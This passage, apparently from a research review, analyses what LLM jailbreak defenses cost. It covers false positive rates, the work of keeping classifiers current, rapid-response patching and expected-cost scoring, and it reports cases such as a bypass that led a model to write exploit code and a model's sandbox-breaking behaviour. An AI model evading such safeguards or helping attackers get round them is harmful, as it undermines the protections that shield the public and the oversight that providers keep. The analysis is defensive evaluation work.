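Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a higher figure the same month. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that classifiers against biological weapons were close to 5% of total inference costs for some models. Those models may have been smaller, or may still have been running older classifiers. Amodei said the expense cuts into Anthropic's margins and worried that competitors could save money by removing their classifiers. A drop from 5% to 1% would give competitors much less reason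 to do so, provided they can build equally cheap defenses.

### Two refusal rates for one generation

The earlier generation's refusal rate also seems to change between papers, from 0.38% in the first to 0.073% in the second. These figures come from different versions of the system, and the researchers measured them differently.

| | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 0.38 percentage points | 0.073% |
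| What it measures | Rise in refusals over the undefended model | Queries that the system refused |
| Sample | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | First week of production traffic |
| Topics blocked | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Limit when setting thresholds | Up to 0.5 points more refusals on WildChat conversations with several turns | 0.1% of WildChat |

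The choice of topics should have raised the second figure. When Sharma and colleagues used a rulebook covering all four kinds of weapons, their improved classifiers had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, well above 0.38%. The stricter limit on refusals most likely explains the lower figure, though counting queries instead of conversations probably reduced it too.

Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the old 0.38% to the final system's 0.05%. In the second paper's table, the drop from the previous generation is about a third, and the final system refused nearly 40% more queries than the two-stage cascade. Part of the advertised improvement therefore came from changing the thresholds and the method of measurement, and the step that saved the most compute may have made refusals slightly more common.

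### How far probes can replace larger classifiers

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also studies probes as a low-compute first check, in a cascade that escalates only uncertain cases to a language model. A case is uncertain when the probe's score is close to the decision threshold. Widening the range of scores that count as uncertain uses more compute and lowers the error rate up to a point, after which the results get worse. Most of the settings tested had overlapping confidence intervals, so the study provides little basis for ranking them.

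*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (October 2026) reports that, at the same false alarm rate, monitors that read a model's internal activity did no better than signals from its behavior, such as how likely it was to begin with a refusal. If that holds generally, a probe may mostly detect requests that the model would have refused anyway. However, the main probe in that study read a single layer, and Anthropic found that its own probe got worse as it read fewer layers, so the two findings may be compatible. A provider should still check how many attacks a probe catches that the model itself doesn't refuse.

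The protected model can also judge the conversation directly. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, append a short instruction after each of Claude's answers to ask whether the conversation was potentially harmful. The model doesn't have to process the conversation again, because its intermediate results are still in the KV cache. If the instruction and verdict totaled 100 tokens, they would add about 0.5% to the tokens in an exchange of the average length that Sharma and colleagues measured.

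On Claude Fable 5, with a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which can be wrong. A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for automatic blocking on general traffic, and self-assessment gives a verdict only after the model has answered. Anthropic uses the method to find misuse and improve its other classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues say it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. In that use, a false alarm may mainly take up a reviewer's time, which a compute figure doesn't include.

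## The work of keeping a defense effective

The time that people spend reviewing flagged conversations is part of the maintenance burden, the recurring work that a defense needs after release.

Keeping a defense effective starts with finding new attacks. In June 2026 Anthropic launched a program on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws, and said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Anthropic also searches its own traffic. The self-assessments that Zhang and colleagues collect from Claude include a priority score for human review. The score helps reviewers because a 1% false positive rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations.

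Once staff have confirmed an attack, engineers retrain the defense and reset its threshold, because retraining also changes the scores of harmless requests. They have to test the defense again whenever the protected model changes. Staff also have to handle complaints from wrongly blocked users, and grant and supervise any special access that professionals who work on dangerous subjects may need.

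Designing a defense and collecting its first training data are one-time work. A developer who reports only what it took to train the first version leaves out all the work that comes after release.

### Why defenses wear out

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a fixed detector falls behind as attackers change their methods. The researchers assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of a website where people voted for prompts that worked, and the researchers sampled popular ones more often. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers compare this to how malware detectors become outdated.

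They assumed attackers didn't know about the detector. Attackers who do know can beat a defense much sooner. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that stronger attacks broke twelve published defenses, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

A defense can also fail without any new attack. Some classifiers use embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text, and updating the model changes those numbers. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that such classifiers can collapse when the embeddings shift by about 1 to 2%, and recommends retraining them with every model update. Probes, which read one model's internal activity, are likely to need retraining too. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months, so retraining can be frequent.

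According to *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a classifier's accuracy can drop from 95% to 80% with no error signal unless someone labels the live traffic, and periodic checks may take days or weeks to find the problem. The paper proposes an alarm that goes off when recent classifier scores no longer resemble earlier ones. It also reports an automatic correction that often failed, so people would still have to fix the classifier. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a similar alarm for changes in the attacks themselves.

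### Learning from a few attacks

If every defense eventually fails, the speed of repair may matter as much as initial strength. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each whole class after seeing only a handful of examples. They tested this on six attack methods. For each method, a language model wrote 1,000 variations of the observed examples, aimed at different harmful goals. They then retrained an input filter, Llama Guard 2, on these variations and on harmless WildChat queries.

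One example per method was enough to cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on new attempts with the same method and by 93.6% on altered versions of it. In one altered version, a filter trained on requests in a simple letter cipher or in ASCII code was tested on requests in Morse code. Across both kinds of test, the success rate was 12% when the filter was trained only on copies of the observed example and about 1.3% when it was trained on the full set of variations.

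Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules. The rules worked well on the original attacks but lost much more of their effect on altered ones, so a provider that relied on them would probably have to patch more often.

Refusals of harmless WildChat queries rose only slightly. The filter had trained on WildChat queries, however, so it may refuse more on other traffic.

The main objection to rapid response is that some attacks have to succeed first. Peng and colleagues assumed that the provider could recognize a harmful answer after sending it. In practice, someone has to find those answers, which is work the benchmark doesn't measure. They also accept that the approach suits cases where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs access for a long time. A patch comes too late if a single answer can do serious damage.

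Later researchers tried to remove more of the human labor. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels after the first month. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of attacks it missed fell from 4% to 0.3%, about the same as when it was retrained with human labels for all the earlier data. This works only while attacks change gradually, because if the detector labels a completely new kind of attack as harmless, it will be retrained on that wrong label.

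They therefore added a second system that combines a suspicious prompt with other harmful questions and checks whether the model answers them. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some new machine-generated attacks that the detector had missed.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defense that updates itself on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, by searching for new jailbreak datasets and research papers. The defense uses a dataset's popularity as a rough sign of quality. That saves labor, but a popular dataset can contain mislabeled examples or ones that an attacker planted.

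### Updates in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the hours for each step of updating a guard model sold by Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Sangfor's staff used to find each attack, label new examples and retrain the guard by hand, and could handle three or four threats a month. From April to June 2026, 15 threats needed attention, or at least five a month, so the manual process would have fallen behind.

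The new process automates the middle of the work. Staff spend about two hours confirming a threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training samples in five hours. Checking and selecting the samples takes another three hours, and retraining the 1.7-billion-parameter guard takes six hours on eight H100 GPUs. The total is about 16 hours, or 24 when the guard needs a second stage of training. The system dealt with 14 of the 15 threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

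The harmless samples were very important. On a new style of role-play prompt, the old guard already caught 97% of the harmful requests but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. After the update, it caught slightly more of the harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones, so almost all the benefit of maintenance in this case was lower over-refusal.

Ming and colleagues release a new version of their guard only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The score, called F1, penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms. Small losses within that limit could add up over many updates, but the first six showed little sign of this. Over that period, the guard's scores rose slightly on five of six general benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on the other.

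The paper compares the new process, which needs two hours of staff time, with the 40 to 90 hours that an update used to take. Those 40 to 90 hours are elapsed time, so the comparison doesn't show how much labor Sangfor saved. If one person had worked throughout, the saving would be at least 95%.

Full automation might save the last two hours, but Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation because it makes the system harder to poison with misleading examples. It also helps with threats that look ordinary. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that detects unusual prompts and learns from them, with a median of two update steps per new attack, compared with four for LlamaGuard. When Ming and colleagues tested it on six new threats, it never adapted to two of them, because misinformation written as plain text didn't look unusual. The number of update steps is a poor measure of maintenance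 if the guard doesn't detect that it needs an update.

### The cost per request

Much of this work costs the same whether a provider serves a thousand people or a hundred million. Let $B$ be the one-off cost of building a defense, $Y$ the number of years it stays in use, $F$ the fixed cost of maintaining it for a year, $N$ the number of requests per year, and $v$ the cost that each request adds. The defense then costs

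$$\frac{B/Y + F}{N} + v$$

per request.

Sangfor's figures can supply part of $F$. At assumed rates of 100 dollars per staff hour and 3 dollars per GPU-hour, one update costs about 344 dollars, and 60 updates a year cost about 21,000 dollars. These totals exclude the cost of the language models that write the training data. If finding attacks, testing new versions and supervising special access bring the yearly total to 300,000 dollars, and the defense cost another 300,000 dollars to build and lasts three years, fixed costs are 400,000 dollars a year.

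For $v$, suppose an answer costs one cent to produce and the defense adds 1% to that. Suppose also that the defense wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests, that one in a hundred of those blocks leads to a complaint, and that each complaint costs 5 dollars to handle.

| Cost per request | Small provider (10 million requests a year) | Large provider (10 billion requests a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Building and fixed maintenance | 4 cents | 0.004 cents |
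| Handling complaints | 0.0025 cents | 0.0025 cents |
| Added compute | 0.01 cents | 0.01 cents |
| Total | About 4.01 cents | About 0.017 cents |

The small provider spends four times as much on building and maintaining the defense as on producing the answer, while the large provider's biggest expense is compute. Comparing defenses by compute alone would therefore be reasonable for the large provider but nearly useless for the small one. Fixed and variable costs are equal at about 3.2 billion requests a year.

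The example exaggerates the gap somewhat, since a popular model attracts more attackers and so needs more updates. Small providers can also buy a guard from a company like Sangfor, which spreads the fixed cost over its customers. Or they can save money immediately by skipping updates, and the attack success rate they reported at release won't change even if the defense becomes less effective.

### The retuning of Claude Fable 5

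Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with deliberately broad filters and spent the following months changing them. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The added labor can't be converted into hours without knowing how many people worked on the safeguards originally.

The first repair came after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government responded on June 12 with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. Over about two weeks, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities,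 so the patch may have prevented little harm.

The next repair aimed instead to block fewer harmless uses. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should block, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It asked internal and external experts for comments, retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules, and checked that it still reacted to harmful and dual-use research.

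The August 7 update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company expected far fewer fallbacks on everyday health and educational questions, such as how to interpret lab results. Professional biologists gained little, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to a weaker model.

Changes to the cybersecurity filters followed on September 1, when Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced 60% fewer false positives from them and about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of the drop came from a policy change, since the new model was allowed to help find vulnerabilities in source code. That part doesn't necessarily mean the filters became more accurate. The June patch had targeted a technique for finding vulnerabilities, so some of the work on it may have been useful for only two months.

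A provider that is slow to fix false positives can lose customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports, without giving figures, that users of one company that routes requests between models wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Anthropic published much less about missed attacks. The August announcement gives no figure for them and says only that the new biology classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. For cybersecurity, the Fable 5.1 system card reports that the classifiers caught nearly all the harmful examples in one test. A large loss of detection on such examples is therefore unlikely, but a test with scores near 100% can't reveal small improvements, and real attackers disguise their requests. Anthropic and outside testers also attacked the safeguards and found no jailbreak of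 critical severity. Miss rates on the same set of disguised attacks before and after each update would have been a better counterpart to the 85% and 60%.

Another reduction came in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers the safeguards as strong as before. The 55% figure can't simply be multiplied with the September figure, because it measures blocked requests and the September figure measures interventions per session.

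Anthropic patched the reported bypass in about two weeks, while harmless users waited 59 days after the launch for the biology update and 84 for the cybersecurity one, although the model was offline for nearly three weeks of that time. This suggests that Anthropic prioritized the bypass, but making a filter more precise may also take longer than making it broader.

### Access for vetted professionals

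Retuning doesn't help people whose legitimate work looks just like an attack. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program for them, which offer models with looser filters to people and organizations it has vetted. The life sciences program, developed with the US government, had enrolled its first participants by September, when Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. Anthropic had expanded both programs by November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

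Such programs have staff take over part of the classifier's job by judging who is asking. That can reduce over-refusal for a virologist without weakening the filter for everyone else, but it adds work that grows with the number of applicants. Staff have to check identities and purposes, watch for stolen or misused accounts, and maintain a second set of filters. Applicants spend time too, and students or independent researchers may find it harder to prove a professional need. A false positive rate that covers only approved users would leave out anyone still waiting or turned away. A provider could report the number of applications, the share it approves and the median wait.

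### Measuring the burden

Staff hours are the closest measure of the actual cost, but the total depends on which tasks are counted. Sangfor's figure of two hours per threat excludes the search for attacks and the review before release. A provider that tracks its engineers' time could report hours per update now, as long as it lists the tasks included. Hours for the whole defense are harder to separate because the same people often work on other products.

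Time to patch is easier to obtain, but reports need to state when the count starts. Suppose attackers first use a jailbreak on March 1, the provider discovers it on March 11 and confirms it on March 12, and a patch goes live on March 13. The time to patch could be reported as one, two or twelve days. Sangfor's 16 hours start when staff begin to confirm a threat, so they exclude the time it went unnoticed. Providers often can't know when an attack was first used, but they can record when they received a report and when they released the fix. They should also publish the false positive rate before and after the patch, because the quickest fix is often to block more requests.

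Retraining runs per year are easy to count but hard to interpret. A provider may retrain twelve times a year because it is careful or because its defense is fragile, and retraining a small guard takes far less compute than retraining a large model. GPU-hours are more informative. At Sangfor, the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe took about 416 GPU-hours of training, including the second stage that two of the updates needed.

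The attack success rate some months after release measures what maintenance achieves. Outsiders can test this for any defense whose original version they can still run. They would run that version and the current one against attacks published since the release, on the same protected model and with thresholds set to the same false positive rate. If the current version does much better, the updates helped. If the two perform equally, a low attack success rate usually means the defense generalizes to new attacks, and a high one usually means the maintenance failed. Piet and colleagues made a similar comparison between their fixed and retrained detectors, using miss rates instead of the success rate of whole attacks.

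## Combining the measures into one number

After measuring the candidate defenses, a provider still has to choose one, and usually none is best on every measure. The provider can settle the choice by combining the measures into one number. A composite score rescales several measures and averages them, while an expected cost converts each one to money and adds them up. Either way, someone has to decide how much delay or over-refusal a drop in the attack success rate (ASR) is worth, and that decision is much harder to see in a composite score than in an expected cost.

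### The Security-Efficiency-Utility score

Wang and colleagues compared guards on security, efficiency and utility. They tested nine guards, four of them in two versions, for a total of 13 configurations. Versions marked "Pre" check the prompt, and those marked "Post" check the answer. SelfDefend's "Intent" version summarizes what the user wants before judging it.

Two measures represent security. One is the ASR, and the other is the pass guardrail rate (PGR), the share of attacks that get past the guard. Wang and colleagues averaged both over nine attacks. Extra delay and extra GPU memory represent efficiency, and the false positive rate (FPR) on OR-Bench represents utility. They then rescaled each measure so that the best guard scores 1 and the worst scores 0:

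$$\text{score} = \frac{x_{\max} - x}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Here $x$ is the guard's result, and $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest results among the 13. The composite score is the plain average of the five rescaled scores. The last column of the table below instead weights security at 60%, efficiency at 20% and utility at 20%, with each aim's weight split equally between its measures.

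| Guard | ASR | PGR | Delay | Memory | FPR | Plain average (rank) | 60/20/20 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 (1) | 0.76 (6) |
| Llama Guard (Post) | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.79 (2) | 0.76 (4) |
| SelfDefend (Intent) | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.79 (3) | 0.78 (2) |
| WildGuard (Post) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.78 (4) | 0.85 (1) |
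| GradientCuff | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.71 (5) | 0.76 (5) |
| GuardReasoner (Post) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 (11) | 0.77 (3) |
| GuardReasoner (Pre) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 (13) | 0.68 (8) |

Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, came first even though about 60% of attacks got past it. The protected model refused many of those, so the ASR was 16.3%. GuardReasoner (Pre) had the lowest ASR, 13.5%, and came last because it was slow, needed a lot of memory and blocked many harmless requests.

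With 60% of the weight on security, WildGuard (Post) leads clearly and Prompt Guard drops to sixth. The scores for third to sixth place are within about 0.01 of each other, so their order means little. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best guard depends on where a provider will use it.

### Choices hidden in the average

A plain average of five measures gives security and efficiency 40% of the weight each, because they have two measures each, and gives utility 20%. Leaving out GPU memory, which matters little to a provider with spare hardware, puts WildGuard (Post) first and Prompt Guard fourth. Leaving out the ASR but keeping the PGR puts Llama Guard (Post) first.

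The PGR also favors output checks. For an input check, it counts every attack prompt that gets through, including those the model then refuses. For an output check, it counts only attacks that end in a harmful answer, so it equals the ASR. Llama Guard's ASR was almost the same in both roles, but its rescaled PGR was 0.31 as an input check and 0.90 as an output check. This explains most of the difference in rank between the input check, which came seventh, and the output check, which came second.

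Rescaling makes each guard's score depend on the other guards in the comparison. SmoothLLM came second to last overall, and few buyers would have considered it, but it had the highest ASR, 30.3%, and so set the bottom of the ASR scale. Without SmoothLLM, the bottom becomes the perplexity filter's 23.9%, and Llama Guard (Post) falls from 0.46 to 0.13 on this measure. Its overall rank drops from second to fourth, behind SelfDefend (Intent) and WildGuard (Post), even though its own results haven't changed.

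The scale also weights the measures in a way that nobody chose. The gap between the highest and lowest ASR, 16.8 percentage points, counts for one full point, and so does the gap between the highest and lowest memory use. A guard with the worst ASR in the group can therefore make up for it completely by using the least memory. A provider might accept that trade on a phone, where memory is scarce, but probably not in a data center.

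The composite score can rank a model with no guard above models with one. Wang and colleagues didn't include the unguarded model in their ranking, but its score would be about 0.68, higher than those of seven of the 13 guards, including both versions of GuardReasoner. Without a guard, every attack reaches the model, and its ASR was 23.7%, but there is no added delay or memory use and no guard to block harmless requests. With the 60/20/20 weights, it would rank 12th of 14, which seems much closer to what a buyer of security products would expect.

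Even with agreed weights, the combined score depends on the attacks and on the protected model. Wang and colleagues measured an ASR of 34.3% when Prompt Guard protected Vicuna. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) tested defenses on an agent and found that Prompt Guard cut the average ASR from 34% to zero, so a composite score based on that test would have rated its security as perfect.

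### The case for a single score

Despite these problems, composite scores are useful because a buyer has to pick one system. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022), a paper on search systems, compares three ways to rank them. An evaluator can set a maximum cost and rank the eligible systems by accuracy, set a minimum accuracy and rank the eligible systems by cost, or combine everything into one score. Only the combined score ranks every system, because the other two methods exclude systems that miss the limit.

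A buyer who picks a guard by comparing five separate measures also weighs them, but without writing the weights down. Publishing the weights at least lets other people dispute them. A combined score is most dangerous when a leaderboard prints nothing else. Wang and colleagues published the rescaled score for every guard and measure, so anyone can recalculate the ranking with other weights.

Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, tried to find better exchange rates than those that rescaling happens to produce. Their platform tested language models for accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and combined the results into a Dynascore. To set the exchange rate for memory, for example, they ordered the models by accuracy and compared each model with the next. For each pair, they divided the difference in memory by the difference in accuracy, then averaged the results:

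$$r_M = \text{average of } \left|\frac{M(x_i) - M(x_{i+1})}{\text{accuracy}(x_i) - \text{accuracy}(x_{i+1})}\right|$$

Here $M(x_i)$ is the result of the $i$-th most accurate model on measure $M$. If one point of accuracy typically goes with half a gigabyte of memory, then saving a gigabyte is worth two points of accuracy. Dividing every measure by its own rate converts it to points of accuracy, and the Dynascore is a weighted average of the converted values:

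$$\text{Dynascore}(x) = \sum_M w_M\,\frac{M(x)}{r_M}$$

Ma and colleagues gave accuracy half the total weight by default. They warned that with equal weights, a useless model could do well because it is fast and needs almost no memory. An unguarded model beats seven guards for the same reason. Ma and colleagues also tried averaging standardized scores, which measure how far each result lies from the mean. With this method, a program that always gave the most common answer beat the language model T5 on two of their four tasks. T5 was far more accurate but used an unusually large amount of memory.

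Users could change the weights and see the new ranking at once. On one task, judging whether a text is positive or negative, a small, fast model called FastText rose from last of seven to third when a user shifted weight to speed and memory.

The Dynascore's exchange rates depend on which models developers have built, so they may not match what users want, and they change whenever someone adds a model. Ma and colleagues call the default rates a starting point.

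The method would work badly on the 13 guards. If the lowest FPR was close to zero, ordering the guards by ASR and comparing neighbors gives an average of about 25 points of FPR for each point of ASR. Over half of that average comes from comparing SelfDefend (Direct), which had by far the highest FPR, with its two neighbors, whose ASRs differ from its own by only 0.2 and 0.3 points. Differences that small could easily be noise, yet they would give over-refusal almost no weight in the combined number.

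### Expected cost per request

Expected cost avoids rescaling by asking what each outcome is worth. For one defense, the average cost per request is

$$E = k + d\,t + (1-a)\,p\,L + a\,m\,H + \frac{M}{N}$$

The first two terms cover compute and delay. $k$ is the cost of the added computation, $t$ is the extra delay in seconds, and $d$ is the price of one second. The third term covers over-refusal, where $a$ is the share of requests that are attacks, $p$ is the FPR on the provider's own traffic, and $L$ is the average loss from blocking a harmless request. The fourth term covers successful attacks, where $m$ is the share of attacks that succeed and $H$ is the average harm from one. The last term divides $M$, the yearly cost of building and maintaining the defense, by $N$, the number of requests a year. A provider could add another term for weaker answers.

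Suppose a million requests include 100 attacks. A second of delay costs a tenth of a cent, and a wrongly blocked request costs 50 cents. The light filter adds 0.05 seconds and blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, while the strict filter adds 0.5 seconds and blocks 0.4%.

| Per million requests | No filter | Light filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added compute | $0 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Added delay | $0 | $50 | $500 |
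| Harmless requests blocked | $0 | $250 | $2,000 |
| Maintenance | $0 | $40 | $80 |
| Total before harm | $0 | $440 | $3,580 |
| Successful attacks | 80 | 20 | 5 |

The strict filter costs $3,140 more than the light one and stops 15 more attacks, so it is the better choice if a successful attack does more than about $209 of harm on average. The light filter stops 60 attacks for $440, so it is better than no filter if the average harm exceeds about $7.

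These break-even points don't change when someone adds another filter to the comparison, but they depend on the assumptions. If a wrongly blocked request costs $5 instead of 50 cents, the strict filter breaks even at about $1,260. If it costs 50 cents but there are only 10 attacks per million requests, the strict filter breaks even at about $2,090.

Two versions of one defense show how much the choice of harmless prompts matters. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to reason about the whole conversation before each answer. One version, trained with a simpler reward and without examples of sensitive but harmless conversations, had an ASR of 0.8% against the X-Teaming attack. It refused 36.7% of the prompts in PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The full version had an ASR of 20.8% and refused 7.0% of the PHTest prompts.

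If compute, delay and maintenance are equal, the stricter version has the lower expected cost when

$$\frac{H}{L} > \frac{1-a}{a}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{strict}} - p_{\text{full}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{strict}}}$$

Suppose that one task in 1,000 is an attack, counting a series of attempts at one harmful goal as one task. With the PHTest results, a successful attack has to be about 1,480 times as bad as a wrongful refusal for the strict version to be the better choice. On XSTest the two versions refused 10.4% and 6.4%, which lowers the ratio to about 200. Both sets contain far more suspicious-looking prompts than ordinary traffic does. If only 2% of harmless requests resembled PHTest and neither version refused any others, the ratio would be about 30. A provider that applied the PHTest results directly to its own traffic would then overestimate the ratio almost fiftyfold.

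### A method from intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced the same problem with intrusion detection systems, which raise an alarm when someone seems to be breaking into a network. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the limiting factor for such systems because intrusions are rare. Lee, Miller and colleagues proposed training detectors to minimize costs, including development, operation, damage from intrusions and the work of responding to them.

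Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, reduced the comparison to two kinds of error. They used a cost ratio $C$, the cost of ignoring an intrusion divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. In the notation above, where $C$ corresponds to $H/L$, their expected cost is

$$(1-a)\,p + C\,a\,m$$

measured in units of one false alarm. They applied it to a detector modeled on one from a 1998 test of simulated traffic at an Air Force base, with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 network sessions. With $C$ set to 500, the best available setting caught 72% of intrusions and raised false alarms in 0.015% of harmless sessions. The expected cost was about 0.009 per session. Ignoring every alarm would have cost about 0.033, so the detector removed almost three-quarters of the expected cost.

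Ulvila and Gaffney concluded that people shouldn't rank detectors by false alarm rate alone, or by the area under the curve of detection against false alarms, a common summary of performance across all settings, because the best detector and setting depend on how often intrusions happen and how much each error costs. They also showed that a detector that is worse at every setting can still be useful as a second check if it makes different mistakes. A guard that ranks near the bottom on its own might therefore be the best partner for the one at the top.

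The costs are hard to find. Ulvila and Gaffney noted that companies are reluctant to share them, and recommended that each organization estimate its own, using industry surveys only as a rough guide. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) also converts computing resources, labor and damage from attacks into dollars.

Some costs overlap. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guard adapted to Taiwan's language and culture, reports that false positives in real use made the service worse for users and raised maintenance costs. A provider that includes complaint handling in $M$ should leave it out of $L$, or it will count the same work twice.

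### Can anyone put a price on catastrophe?

The hardest number to supply is $H$. For fraud, a provider can start from typical losses. For biological weapons, it would have to estimate the chance that one successful jailbreak leads to mass deaths, and put a price on those deaths. People disagree enormously about both.

In the hypothetical example, suppose that a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage. If one successful jailbreak in 10 billion leads to a catastrophe, $H$ is $10 and the light filter is the best choice. If one in a million does, $H$ is $100,000. Once $H$ is above about $99,000, blocking every request costs less than using even the strict filter. The recommendation therefore ranges from a light filter to blocking every request, depending on a probability that nobody can measure.

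However, every threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm, even if nobody states it. In the Air Force example, an administrator who chose the detector's least sensitive setting would be acting as if a missed intrusion were less than eight times as bad as a false alarm. The most sensitive setting would make sense only if a missed intrusion were more than 38 times as bad.

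Standard rules for setting thresholds imply prices too. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two such rules for guard models. One maximizes the share of attacks caught minus the FPR, a quantity known as the Youden index. This minimizes expected cost only when

$$\frac{H}{L} = \frac{1-a}{a}$$

Averaging the missed-attack rate and the wrongful-block rate with equal weight treats one missed attack as being as bad as one wrongful block when half the test set is attacks. With 100 attacks per million requests, it treats a missed attack as 9,999 times as bad. The relative weight of the two errors therefore depends on how common attacks are, not on how harmful they are.

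The other rule sets the threshold at the lowest score among all known harmful examples, so the guard misses none of them. Anyone who follows it accepts any number of wrongful blocks to catch one more known attack. A single mislabeled example could make the guard block a large share of harmless traffic.

The implied price is a reason to make the choice openly, but it isn't necessarily the right price, because a provider may have copied a default threshold that implies an absurd one. It seems best to publish the break-even point instead of one total. In the example, the strict filter is better than the light one if a successful jailbreak has more than about a one in 480 million chance of causing the $100 billion catastrophe. Experts who can't agree on the exact probability might still agree on whether it is above or below that figure.

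A provider can also calculate the cost separately for each kind of harm. A single $H$ averaged over rude poems and nerve agents would lead to a filter that is too strict for poems and too lax for weapons. With separate values, a very high $H$ for biological weapons would justify blocking most requests about biology without shutting down the whole service, much as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5.

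A single total also hides who bears the losses. A provider that counted only its own losses would set $H$ far too low, because most of the harm from attacks falls on other people. Anyone who publishes an expected cost should therefore list whose losses it includes.

### What a jailbreak costs the attacker

Some researchers instead measure how much effort or money a defense forces an attacker to spend. Miah and colleagues define the cost per successful jailbreak as the average effort spent on each harmful goal, $b$, divided by the ASR. Their Defense Robustness Index divides this by the same figure for the undefended model:

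$$\text{DRI} = \frac{b_{\text{defended}}/\text{ASR}_{\text{defended}}}{b_{\text{undefended}}/\text{ASR}_{\text{undefended}}}$$

An index of 5 means that each success takes five times as much effort as before. The ASR doesn't measure this effort, even though a model that takes ten attempts to jailbreak is harder to break than one that takes a single attempt. Across seven multi-turn attacks, the index for the full version of TRACE ranged from 3.1 to 121.9.

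Miah and colleagues measure effort in conversation turns for some attacks and in complete attempts or search steps for others, so averaging the index across attacks would make little sense. The index is also unstable when attacks rarely succeed. The value of 121.9 comes from an attack called ICON, which succeeded on 2 of 120 goals, an ASR of 1.7%. One more success would have lowered the index to about 81, and one fewer would have doubled it.

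The average may also mislead an attacker with one particular goal. If jailbreaks succeed easily for some goals and never for others, the average cost per success can be low even when that attacker's goal is unachievable.

The index also doesn't count harm to other users. The stricter version of TRACE, which refused more than a third of the PHTest prompts, would have an index of at least 109 against X-Teaming, compared with 6.4 for the full version. A model that refused everything would have an infinite index.

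Money is easier to interpret than turns of conversation. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which they define as one that works on at least 75% of harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The work comes from the safety research organization FAR.AI. Their simulated attacker picks random combinations of known techniques and tries each on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker tests the combination on about a hundred requests to make sure that it is reliable. Roughly,

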